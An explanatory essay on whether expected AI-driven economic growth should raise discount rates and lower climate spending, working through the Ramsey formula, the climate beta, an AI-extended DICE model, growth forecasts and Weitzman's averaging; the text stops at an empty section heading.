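# Should expected economic growth from AI raise discount rates and reduce spending on climate change?

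## How expected growth enters the discount rate

Economists use discounting to compare costs and benefits that arrive at different times. They reduce the value of a future benefit by a percentage, the discount rate, for each year of delay. At 5% a year, $100 due next year is worth about $95 today. The reduction compounds, so long delays shrink values drastically. In *Discounting*, Gollier (2024) calculates that $100 due in a century is worth 76 cents today at the same rate.

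Climate policy is unusually sensitive to the discount rate because the people who cut emissions pay now, and most of the benefit arrives a century or two later. Raising the rate by one percentage point can move a policy's estimated benefits from well above its costs to well below them.

Economists discount future benefits for several reasons, and expected growth is the one relevant to AI. They generally expect future people to be richer, and they count an extra dollar as worth less to someone rich. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some papers set the threshold at growth above 30% a year, compared with roughly 2% in Western countries over the last century. Such AI could make future people much richer much sooner, which, by the usual reasoning, seems to justify spending less today on a stable climate.

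### The Ramsey formula

The standard expression is short:

discount rate = ρ + ηg

The formula is named after Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. Later economists derived it from his model, and it does not appear in his paper.

The last term, g, is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. It is a forecast, and the only one of the three terms that can eventually be checked against actual growth.

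The Greek letter η (eta) measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. At η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them; at η = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Gollier explains η with a thought experiment in which Croesus consumes twice as much as John, and a policy would take $1 from John and give a larger sum to Croesus. If an impartial person who does not know which of the two they will be would require that sum to be at least $4, then η is 2. The same reasoning applies if John lives today and Croesus lives 35 years from now, in an economy where 2% annual growth doubles consumption over that time. Turning $1 into $4 over 35 years takes a return of 4% a year, which is η times the growth rate, g. If the economy grew at 4% instead, Croesus would consume four times as much as John, the impartial person would require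 $16, and the discount rate would be 8%.

η can reflect two separate ideas. One is that additional goods improve a person's life less the more they already have, so a second bathroom helps much less than the first. The other is prioritarianism, the moral view that a gain in wellbeing matters less when it goes to someone already well off. Someone who accepts the first idea but rejects prioritarianism will want a lower η than someone who accepts both.

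That leaves ρ (rho), pure time preference, which discounts future wellbeing only because it comes later. Gollier sets it at zero between generations. The value today of one dollar at time t is e^(−ρt) × (Cₜ/C₀)^(−η), where C₀ is consumption per person now and Cₜ is consumption per person then. Growth enters through the ratio Cₜ/C₀, so its effect depends on how much richer people are when the benefit arrives, whatever path consumption took to get there. If consumption grows steadily at rate g, the formula simplifies to e^(−(ρ+ηg)t).

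### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known fight over these letters began in 2006, when Nicholas Stern and colleagues at the UK Treasury published a review of the economics of climate change. They concluded that strong, immediate cuts in emissions would cost far less than the damage they prevented. William Nordhaus of Yale, whose DICE model joined the climate and the economy in one set of equations, answered that a more gradual policy was better. (Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, died on 30 October 2026 aged 85, according to Newsroom America's *Nobel Laureate Economist William Nordhaus Dies at 85* (2026), which cites the university's newsletter, Yale Today.)

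Most of the difference between Stern and Nordhaus came from the discount rate. In Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change*, the philosopher John Broome put Stern's rate at 1.4% and Nordhaus's at roughly 6%. A trillion dollars' worth of goods a century away is worth $247 billion today at Stern's rate and $2.5 billion at Nordhaus's. Other sources put Nordhaus's rate lower. Kemp and Van Doren, in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, give 5.5%, and *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives 4.5% for the long term. Even at 4.5%, the same goods are worth only about $11 billion today.

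Stern and Nordhaus disagreed partly about ethics. Stern built his discount rate from a ρ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%. He included the 0.1% only to allow for the chance of human extinction, and otherwise gave later lives the same weight as present ones. Ramsey had taken a similar view. Beard and Kaczmarek recount in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that he called discounting wellbeing for its date "ethically indefensible", but kept the term in his mathematics because real savers are impatient. Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5%, which gives wellbeing 50 years away about half the weight of wellbeing now, and wellbeing 300 years away about 1%.

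The 1% figure is hard to defend directly, and the better defences of a positive ρ argue against setting it at zero. Building on work by Tjalling Koopmans, Kenneth Arrow argued that a ρ of zero would require too much of the living, because if there are endlessly many future generations and saving earns a return, tiny benefits to each of them can justify enormous sacrifices now. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn argued that people may care more about their own children than about strangers, and that a generation may likewise care more about its near descendants than its remote ones.

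Stronger aversion to inequality (a higher η) usually means asking more of the well-off, but here it lowers what people alive today owe, because they are poorer than future people are expected to be. Partha Dasgupta agreed with Stern about ρ but thought an η of 1 was far too low, and suggested 2 or 3. Beard and Kaczmarek quote a sharp reply to such values from Stern and his colleague Taylor. With an η of 3, a transfer from a wealthy person to someone with a fifth of their resources would still do good even if more than 99% of the money were lost on the way. Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus favoured redistribution on that scale among people alive now. The question has force, because anyone who cites the wealth of future people as a reason to spend less on them ought to accept what the same η implies about the poor of today.

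The two sides also disagreed about whether ethics should set the rate at all. Nordhaus accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire", meaning that Stern was imposing a planner's morals on everyone else, and based his own rate on the returns people accept in markets. Broome answered that markets reveal how impatient people are about their own lives, not what they think they owe to others. He also denied that economists threaten democracy by arguing for an ethical view, since the public still decides. *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (Kelleher 2024) examines four reasons economists have given for tying discount rates to market interest rates, and concludes that philosophers have rightly criticized three of them but missed the point of the fourth.

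Discount rates based on market data also vary. Kemp and Van Doren point out that Nordhaus's recent preferred rate of 4.5% and the Biden administration's 2% both start from the same US Treasury yields. The rates differ because Nordhaus and the administration treat risk and uncertainty differently.

A forecast of rapid AI growth immediately raises the discount rate for those in this second dispute who derive it from ethics and so put the new g into the formula. Those who infer the rate from markets have no reason to change it until interest rates change. The first dispute, over ρ, hardly matters here, because Stern's own ρ and η with growth of 10% give a discount rate of 10.1%, well above anything Nordhaus proposed.

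### How far the experts disagree

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues asked 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals about the components of the discount rate, and 185 gave numbers. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to philosophers, whose figures below come from *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023). The public's figures come from *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025).

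| Group | ρ | η |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | median 0.5%, range 0 to 8% | median 1, range 0 to 5 |
| Philosophers | median 0.075% | median 1.25 |
| 79,273 laypeople in 76 countries | average about 3% | average 2.0 for men, 2.5 for women |

The philosophers' row rests on only 14 answers for ρ and 10 for η. Dong and colleagues derived the laypeople's values from survey measures of patience and appetite for risk, rather than asking for ρ and η directly. They rescaled these measures to fit the range of the economists' answers, so the level of the laypeople's figures depends partly on those answers.

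Despite the spread, over three-quarters of the economists found an overall discount rate of 2% acceptable, and so did all but one of the philosophers who gave a range. But this agreement assumes ordinary growth. The economists' median forecast for long-run growth was 1.6% a year, the highest was 5%, and nobody asked them what discount rate they would accept if growth were 10%.

Most respondents departed from the formula. Their own values for ρ, η and g implied an average rate of about 3.5%, but they recommended 2.3% on average. Respondents whose ηg was one percentage point higher recommended a rate only 0.15 points higher on average. This compares different people whose forecasts fell within a narrow range, so it is weak evidence of how any one of them would respond to an AI boom. Still, many explained in writing why they departed from the formula, and uncertainty about the future and the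 growing scarcity of environmental goods were among the most common reasons.

### The official American number

Governments use the discount rate to calculate the social cost of carbon, the value today of all the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A regulation passes the cost-benefit test if it prevents emissions for less than this amount per tonne.

The official social cost of carbon in the United States has changed sharply between administrations, and much of the change came from discounting. The first official estimate under Barack Obama was $42 a tonne for emissions in 2020. Donald Trump's first administration cut it to $7 or less. The Biden administration used $51 from 2021 and raised it to $190 in 2023. Kemp and Van Doren reran GIVE, the main model behind the $190 estimate, and got $78 with the settings for a 3% near-term discount rate and $183 with those for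 2%. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% therefore accounts for most of the rise from $51 to $190. When they varied only the discounting parameters ρ and η, using values from the literature, the estimates ranged from $39 to $279.

As far as public reporting shows, the US government had no official figure for the social cost of carbon as of late 2026. Trump's Executive Order 14154, signed at the start of his second term, told agencies to stop considering it. Jeffrey Clark, then the White House's acting regulatory chief, explained how to apply the order in a memo of 5 May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). Agencies may put a dollar value on climate damage only where their governing statutes plainly require it, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Clark expected such cases to be "few to none", according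 to Argus Media, and wanted agencies to count only domestic effects in them unless the law required more. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency went further and rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis of federal climate regulation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

Clark's stated reason for the change of policy was that the estimates are too uncertain to use. The change did not come from a new discount rate, and Clark's reason is different from the argument that future people will be rich.

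### A trillion-dollar loss at four growth rates

Suppose climate change will cause a loss of $1 trillion in 50 years. Assume continuous compounding, with ρ = 1% and η = 1, so that only the growth rate varies.

| Growth (g) | Discount rate | Consumption per person in 50 years, compared with now | Value today of the $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 2.7 times | $223 billion |
| 4% | 5% | 7.4 times | $82 billion |
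| 10% | 11% | 148 times | $4 billion |
| 30% | 31% | 3.3 million times | under $200,000 |

In the bottom row of the table, preventing a trillion-dollar disaster would not be worth the price of a modest house, because people would be so rich by then. World output per person was about $18,000 in 2020, and multiplying that by the 3.3 million in the third column gives roughly $59 billion a year for the average person. A trillion dollars spread across the world would be a trivial loss to people that rich. If this result is absurd, it is because it assumes that 30% growth lasts for half a century.

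A shorter boom reduces the present value of the loss much less. If growth is 10% for ten years and then 2% for forty, people end up about six times as rich as today, and the loss is worth about $100 billion now. That is less than half its value under steady 2% growth, but 25 times its value under steady 10% growth.

Expecting an AI boom would also make the ethical disagreement over η matter much more than the one over ρ, which economists argued about for years. Lowering ρ from 1% to zero multiplies every value in the table by 1.65, regardless of growth. Raising η from 1 to 2 divides the value by 2.7 when growth is 2%, and by 148 when growth is 10%, which reduces $4 billion to about $28 million.

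### The argument from AI growth

The case for spending less on climate change because of AI can now be set out premise by premise.

1. AI will greatly raise the growth of consumption per person.
2. Richer people gain less from extra consumption.
3. So the discount rate should rise.
4. The benefits of cutting emissions, before discounting, stay the same.
5. So we should spend less on cutting emissions now.

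No prominent economist or commentator seems to have argued in print that expected growth from AI should raise discount rates and so reduce climate spending, though each step of the argument is familiar. *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) states that faster technological progress means higher growth, hence a higher discount rate and a lower social cost of carbon. The paper does not mention AI at that point, and it warns against very optimistic assumptions about technology, which can play down the urgency of cutting emissions, rather than recommending the conclusion. Thomas Schelling had already made the central moral point in 1995, when he observed that spending on the climate moves income from the present to people who will probably be better off, "an unaccustomed direction for redistributing income".

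Premise 1 is a forecast. Almost everyone in this literature accepts premise 2, and the dispute is over how large the effect is. The step to 3 is sound for anyone who uses the Ramsey formula, but the legal scholars Revesz and Shahabian raised a problem with using averages long before the current AI boom. The g in the formula describes the average person, and much climate damage will fall on people far poorer than that. If most of the gains from AI went to the owners of AI companies, a farmer in Bangladesh in 2076 might be little richer than one today, and average growth would be the wrong number for weighing that farmer's losses.

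Only premise 4 does not come from the formula. Economists use the discount rate to value a given loss, but it does not determine how large the loss will be. In the GIVE model, the same rise in sea level costs more in a richer world because there is more to flood.

The last step also assumes that adding up costs and benefits is enough to decide what to do. Broome doubts this because emitting greenhouse gases harms people, and we should normally compensate people we harm, even when we gain more than they lose. Kemp and Van Doren similarly argue that if Mexican factories polluted Texas, few people would accept that Mexico owed nothing because Americans are richer.

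The same conclusion also follows without comparing rich and poor. Money spent on abatement could be invested elsewhere, and if that investment would be worth more than the damage prevented, future people would prefer the proceeds. Kemp and Van Doren give the example of spending $10 trillion today to prevent $100 trillion of damage in a century. Invested at 3% a year, the $10 trillion would grow to more than $190 trillion, far more than the damage. At 2%, it would reach only about $70 trillion, so prevention is the better choice. AI could make investing much more attractive. If investments in AI returned 10% a year for 50 years, $6.7 billion set aside now would cover the trillion-dollar loss in the earlier example.

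This version depends on someone making the investment and keeping it for the people who suffer the damage. If the money saved on abatement is spent on present consumption, future people get the warmer climate and no fund, and the argument must then rely on their being rich anyway. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change noted in 2014 that no safe asset lasts as long as climate damage does, so nobody can guarantee the return. A stake in AI companies is far from safe. Gollier's form of the argument compares a safe project with the best safe alternative, so a high average return on a risky asset is not the relevant comparison.

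## Whether faster growth lowers the value of cutting emissions

Economic growth changes the damage from a tonne of carbon as well as the rate used to discount it. A richer world has more buildings to flood, and it burns more fuel unless its energy is clean. The argument from AI growth omits these effects because it is based on a fixed sum of damage, which a higher discount rate can only shrink.

Let β (beta) be the percentage by which climate damage rises when income rises by 1%. A loss that would cost D at today's incomes then costs D × (Cₜ/C₀)^β at time t. Discounting values each of those dollars at e^(−ρt) × (Cₜ/C₀)^(−η). Multiplying the two gives

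value today = D × e^(−ρt) × (Cₜ/C₀)^(β−η)

With steady growth, Cₜ/C₀ equals e^(gt), and the effective discount rate on D becomes

ρ + (η − β)g

Growth makes each dollar of damage matter less, which η measures, and makes the damage cost more dollars, which β measures. The effect of growth on the value of cutting emissions depends on the difference between η and β. In the table, warming that would cost $1 trillion at today's incomes occurs 50 years from now, and ρ is 1%.

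| β | η | Effective rate | Value today at 2% growth | Value today at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% + g | $223 billion | $4 billion |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1% + 1.5g | $135 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | $607 billion | $607 billion |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1% + 0.5g | $368 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 | 2 | 1% + g | $223 billion | $4 billion |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1% − 0.5g | $1 trillion | $7.4 trillion |

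When β and η are both 1, the effects of growth cancel out, and an AI boom gives no reason to spend less. With β at 1 and η at 1.5, moving from 2% to 10% growth divides the value of cutting emissions by about 7, compared with about 400 for a fixed loss. The original argument keeps its full force only if η is high. With β at 1, setting η at 2, as Dasgupta was willing to, gives the same figures as setting η at 1 gives for a fixed loss.

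### How large β is

*The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) begins with a simple model in which growth raises damage in two ways. Richer people have more to lose at any given temperature. Extra output also brings extra emissions, and each further degree does more harm than the one before. If damage rises with the square of warming and takes a fixed share of income, β is about 2. If a given amount of warming costs the same number of dollars however rich people are, β is still about 1, because of the added emissions. So the loss is "fixed" only if damage doesn't depend on income and growth adds no emissions.

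They then ran Nordhaus's DICE model 50,000 times, varying ten uncertain inputs, to estimate β, which measures how the benefit of removing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide changes with consumption. β was between 0.9 and 1 for the rest of this century. With little climate policy, it fell to about 0.5 after two hundred years.

That late fall in β has little to do with growth. In some of the runs, the climate was unusually sensitive, which made people poorer and emission cuts more valuable, lowering the correlation between income and the value of cuts. When Dietz and colleagues let only productivity vary, β stayed between 1.02 and 1.06 at every date they reported. An AI boom is a productivity shock, so this range is probably the better estimate for it.

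This result rests on limited evidence. DICE normally assumes that damage is proportional to income. Dietz and colleagues relaxed this assumption, but their only direct evidence on how damage at a given temperature varies with income was one model-based study by Anthoff and Tol, and they call the evidence very thin. Schelling thought that poor countries' best defence against climate change might be their own development, which would mean a lower β. The runs also used only ordinary productivity shocks. Growth of 10% a year for 50 years would make people 148 times as rich as today, and nobody has data on people that rich. They might own 148 times as much exposed property, or they might have moved most of it to safer places.

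β has a further effect that the formula for certain growth leaves out. Cutting emissions pays off most in futures where people are rich, which makes it poor insurance, and finance theory adds a risk premium to the discount rate of such a project. With β at 1, Dietz and colleagues put the premium at about five percentage points if taken from stock returns, and 0.2 points if taken from the swings in DICE's own growth. They still found that a higher β raises the value of cutting emissions overall, since the added damage outweighs the added discounting. They warn against using the higher rate on damage estimates that have not been scaled up for growth. Anyone who raises the discount rate for AI and keeps an old damage forecast is making much the same mistake.

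### A climate model with AI in it

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to the 2023 version of DICE. In the model, AI speeds up productivity growth and automates work. Its data centres emit more carbon per dollar of capital than the rest of the economy, but AI also reduces emissions elsewhere at no cost and helps people adapt to warming.

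In the milder of two scenarios, AI matters about as much as earlier information technology, and income per person grows at 2.1% a year. In the stronger one, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth rises to 4.1% by 2100, compared with 1.8% in DICE without AI. If climate policy stays as weak as it is now, AI adds 0.1°C to warming in 2100 in the milder scenario and 0.8°C in the stronger one, where total warming reaches 4.2°C.

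Ye and colleagues set ρ at 1.1% and η at 1.35, the averages from the survey of economists by Drupp and colleagues. Damage at a given temperature is a fixed share of output. By the formula above, each extra point of growth should then add about 0.35 points to the effective discount rate, before counting the extra warming. The model gives these optimal carbon prices, in 2019 dollars per tonne:

| Scenario | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
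|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $69 | $79 | $132 | $356 |
| Mild AI growth (2.1%) | $53 | $61 | $105 | $291 |
| Strong AI growth (4.1%) | $36 | $46 | $105 | $557 |

So strong growth lowers the price at first. It also lowers spending on abatement in 2030, to $300 billion from $370 billion without AI. By 2050, spending is higher than without AI ($1.8 trillion against $1.4 trillion) despite the lower price, because there are more emissions to cut. By 2100, it is about eight times as high as without AI.

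The early fall could come from adaptation or from discounting, and adaptation clearly matters. When Ye and colleagues switched adaptation off, the best policy under strong growth cut 45% of emissions in 2050, compared with 40% without AI and 37% with adaptation on. Spending in 2030 was also higher than without AI, at $410 billion, but this is weak evidence because the model appears to have a built-in limit on emissions cuts that year. The share cut was 24% in both runs and in the runs that held warming to 2°C.

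Adaptation cannot explain all of the 48% fall in the 2025 price, because it removes at most 42% of damage in the model. Discounting probably accounts for the rest, partly because investment in AI is so high at the start of the model. Judging by the ratios in the paper, it is something like $20 trillion in 2025, far more than was actually spent. That makes people poorer at first, so the future is richer by comparison.

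The lower price also assumes that later governments will cut emissions, reaching net zero by 2100 if growth is strong. If policy stays weak instead, a tonne emitted in 2025 does $105 of damage under strong AI growth and $84 without AI. So if a government doubts that its successors will act, the model implies that strong AI growth raises the value of cutting emissions now.

The choice of discounting method or climate damage estimate affects the price more than AI does. Under strong growth, the 2025 price is $76 with Stern's discounting and $29 with Nordhaus's, while two alternative damage estimates give $19 and $313. Growth of 4.1% is also modest for AI, far below what AI companies predict. At those predicted rates, the gap between η and β would matter far more, and so would the energy sources used to power the growth.

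### Goods that money cannot replace

The Ramsey formula treats consumption as a single good that grows steadily more abundant. AI might multiply the supply of software and perhaps houses, but it will not make more coral reefs, and people who have more of everything else may pay more to keep the reefs they have.

Gollier handles this by subtracting x, the yearly rate at which the good's value rises relative to other goods, from the discount rate. He credits Malinvaud (1953) with the idea that each good can have its own discount rate, and lists Hoel and Sterner (2007) and Sterner and Persson (2008) among those who extended it. In Hoel and Sterner's model, x depends on how easily other goods can replace the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is high between butter and margarine and low between drinking water and any other good. If the supply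 of the scarce good is constant, x is g divided by σ.

Take ρ = 1% and η = 1 again, and suppose σ is 0.5. At 2% growth the ordinary discount rate is 3% and x is 4%, so the rate for reefs is −1%. At 10% growth the ordinary rate is 11%, x is 20%, and the rate for reefs is −9%. Faster growth then makes saving them more urgent. If σ were 2, the rate for reefs would rise from 2% to 6%, and the case for saving them would weaken as growth sped up. (These sums hold while such goods are a small part of what people value.)

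Sterner and Persson put a scarce environmental good of this kind into DICE and found that its rising price could justify as much abatement as a low discount rate does. Their result depends on a low σ, which is hard to measure, and AI may create substitutes nobody has thought of. But spending on wilderness and endangered species has grown enormously over the past century, as people got richer and had more other things to enjoy. The same problem is greater for lives lost to heat or famine, since people generally pay more for safety as they get richer.

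### Victims who stay poor

Revesz and Shahabian's objection to using average growth could matter a lot if AI raises average growth to 10% while a farming village grows at 1%. With ρ = 1% and η = 1, a $1,000 loss in the village in 50 years is worth $4 today if the discount rate is based on average growth, and $368 if it is based on the village's own growth.

The villagers' warming depends on everyone's emissions. If the world economy grew fast and still burned fossil fuels, they would get the extra heat without the extra money. That is worse than the case the formula describes, in which the growth that raises the damage also makes the victims rich. DICE-AI cannot represent this because it has a single representative household, and Ye and colleagues left out income distribution.

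The objection would be much weaker if those who gained most from growth shared their gains. A world 148 times as rich could compensate every flooded village at trivial cost. But counting on this compensation means assuming generosity as well as growth, and the current gap between rich and poor countries gives little reason to expect that generosity.

### The bet that AI will solve the problem

Some technology leaders make the simpler argument that AI will stop climate change, not just make its victims richer. In a September 2024 essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI listed "fixing the climate" among the "astounding triumphs" to come. Temple (2024) replied in MIT Technology Review that nobody could promise this, and that the claim reflected a misunderstanding of the nature of the problem.

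The best-known version is from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. TechSpot reported that, when asked whether the world could meet AI's energy needs and still keep its conservation targets, he said "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway". He added that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Invezz (2024) carried the remark on 8 October. In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus pointed to Schmidt's large financial stake in AI and asked whether its benefits to society were worth the gamble. Schmidt has since co-founded Bolt, which will power data centres in West Texas, starting with natural gas and adding renewables, according to Fortune (2026).

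Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, repeated the idea to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in September 2026. He expected the world to use "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years, but told anyone who wanted to "turn a corner on climate change" to "lean into AI". He did not say which technology would turn that corner. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) lists more specific hopes, including a "perfect battery" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) and carbon removal (Dario Amodei of Anthropic). It also likens Huang's promises to Nordhaus's early models, in which future people would be rich enough to afford the damage, though Huang did not mention discounting. An investor made an argument similar to Huang's in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026).

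Much of the criticism is about politics. Jacobin notes that carbon removal earns nobody a profit unless a government pays for it, and better technology does not change that. A commentator in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) imagined people asking a superintelligence how to live longer and more prosperous lives, and being told to decarbonise at once. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) expect fossil fuels to meet most of AI's added energy demand, and see little reason to think that an AI able to solve the crisis will arrive before it is too late. They also dismiss forecasts of such an AI as pure speculation. That dismissal is much harder to defend, but their worry about timing does not depend on it.

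The published evidence that AI helps the climate is patchy. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a review published by campaigners against fossil fuels, checked prominent claims of such benefits. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Most were about older, narrower kinds of machine learning, which the new data centres are not being built to run.

A team led by Nicholas Stern calculated in 2025 that AI could cut yearly emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035, or 14 to 24% of emissions in the sectors it covered. The International Energy Agency's estimate for 2035 is 1.4 billion tonnes. Ye and colleagues assumed a cut of 3 billion tonnes and still found that AI raised emissions overall, because the growth it caused outweighed the savings. To avoid raising emissions under today's weak policies, AI would have to reduce the carbon emitted per dollar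 of output by about 28% in the mild scenario and 90% in the strong one, which is comparable to moving the whole world from Pakistan's level to Sweden's.

These numbers do not rule out Schmidt's view, because the agency left out breakthroughs and he is betting on one. If AI did make carbon removal nearly free, preventing a tonne of emissions today would avoid only the harm that tonne would do before it was removed. Someone who gives that outcome a 50% chance should still count roughly half the value of preventing a tonne.

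A government can tax carbon and let AI grow, so the choice Schmidt offers between them is unnecessary. In DICE-AI the two even reinforce each other, because unchecked warming reduces the returns on AI. Under strong growth, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 5.1% if climate policy stays weak and 12.7% if the world holds warming to 2°C.

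## Uncertain growth and the risk of extinction

The tables so far treat each growth rate as certain. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explicitly made the same assumption when they calculated that 30% growth would raise real interest rates to 31%. But nobody knows whether AI will cause a boom, and a possible boom lowers the value of climate spending much less than the Ramsey formula implies when applied to average growth.

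### Forecasts of AI growth

The highest forecasts tend to come from people who build AI. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list these predictions to dispute them. They are optimistic about the technology and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even at 4.7%, the economy would double in 15 years. At 16.6%, it would grow tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30.

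Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, rather than on human company, land or other things it cannot supply. Firms need buyers for the extra output and reasons to invest. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI has to speed up research enough to make technology grow explosively.

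Economists question the requirement about spending most. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of software, which is about 2% of the US economy. If AI made all software free, output would rise, but the other 98% of the economy would still need land, energy and people, so growth would depend on whatever AI does worst. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model of such "weak links" puts output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, its own simulation of AI and the economy, such bottlenecks slowed growth even less than its builders had expected.

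Surveys support the sceptics of rapid growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists gave an average chance of 14% to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, they forecast growth of only 3.5%. The experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Fast technical progress since the survey may therefore not have changed many minds about growth.

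*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet between some participants in this debate. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. At those odds, MacAskill's side would profit on average only if the chance of such a year is above 20%.

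The date of the boom matters less for climate policy than for the bet. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, but much of the damage from today's emissions falls around then or later, and a boom that begins in 2045 would still make the people of 2100 very rich. The sceptics' own baseline would also greatly reduce the present value of future losses if it lasted. The fixed trillion-dollar loss in 50 years is worth $223 billion today at 2% growth, $153 billion if growth is 4.5% for 15 years and 2% afterwards, and $64 billion if growth stays at 4.5%.

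Some critics would rather not use growth forecasts. The philosopher Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, argued that over such long horizons, and with so much uncertainty, a discount rate is at best a poor guide to climate policy. But any policy still implies a growth forecast. A government that assumes 2% growth forever, for example, gives an AI boom no chance. It can avoid relying on a single forecast by assigning probabilities to several growth rates, though somebody still has to choose those probabilities.

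### Averaging over a boom and no boom

Suppose growth will be either 10% a year or 1% a year, with even odds, and will stay there. With ρ = 1% and η = 1, the discount rate is 11% in the boom and 2% otherwise. Preventing the trillion-dollar loss in 50 years is worth $4 billion today in the boom and $368 billion without it, for an average of $186 billion. Using average growth of 5.5% instead gives a discount rate of 6.5% and wrongly values the loss at $39 billion.

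Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, drew out the consequences in 1998. What a policy is worth depends on the average of the discount factors (the value today of a future dollar in each scenario), and an average of the rates gives a different and lower figure. The certainty-equivalent rate is the single rate that reproduces the correct average. In this example it is 3.4% over 50 years, and it falls as the horizon lengthens:

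| Years until the benefit | Value today of $1,000 in the boom | Value today without the boom | Average | Certainty-equivalent rate | Rate with a 10% chance of a bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $896 | $980 | $938 | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | $333 | $819 | $576 | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| 50 | $4 | $368 | $186 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 2 cents | $135 | $68 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 200 | almost nothing | $18 | $9 | 2.3% | 1.1% |

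The rate falls because the boom scenario contributes less to the sum at longer horizons. After a century it contributes 2 cents, so nearly all the value comes from the slow-growth scenario, and the rate moves towards that scenario's 2%. This requires the difference in growth to persist. If a new coin toss decided growth each year, good and bad years would mostly cancel out, and the rate would be 6.4% at every horizon.

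The last column of the table gives a 10% chance to a bust, in which consumption shrinks by 1% a year, and 45% to each of the other two scenarios. The discount rate in the bust is zero, since ρ and ηg cancel. Over a century, the bust accounts for more than half of the total value, despite its low probability. The risk of sudden collapse has a similar effect. In an example with η at 2 and ordinary growth of 2%, Gollier found that a 1% yearly chance of consumption halving lowers the discount rate for a safe benefit from 3.82% to 0.71%.

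So a possible boom reduces the value of a fixed benefit by roughly the probability of the boom, and no more. Someone who sees a 20% chance of 10% growth for 50 years, and otherwise expects 2% growth, should cut the value they place on preventing the trillion-dollar loss from $223 billion to $179 billion.

The same averaging applies to disagreement about ρ and η. Dong and colleagues calculated a social cost of carbon for each layperson in their data. The average was six times the figure for someone with average preferences, because a few patient people raise the average a great deal.

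### A puzzle about averaging

In 2004, Gollier challenged Weitzman's argument by calculating what a dollar invested now would be worth later, instead of what a future benefit is worth now. Over 50 years, a dollar grows to $245 at 11% and to $2.72 at 2%. The average is about $124, which corresponds to a yearly return of 9.6%. The same uncertainty therefore seems to justify a rate of 3.4% by Weitzman's method or 9.6% by Gollier's. Over longer horizons, the second rate rises towards the highest possible rate rather than the lowest.

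Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. Averaging the future sums treats a dollar in the boom as equal to a dollar without it, but people in the boom are 148 times as rich as people today, so an extra dollar is worth far less to them. When each future dollar is weighted by its value to the people who receive it, both methods give the same answer, and the discount rate is still lower for more distant years.

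### When the damage differs too

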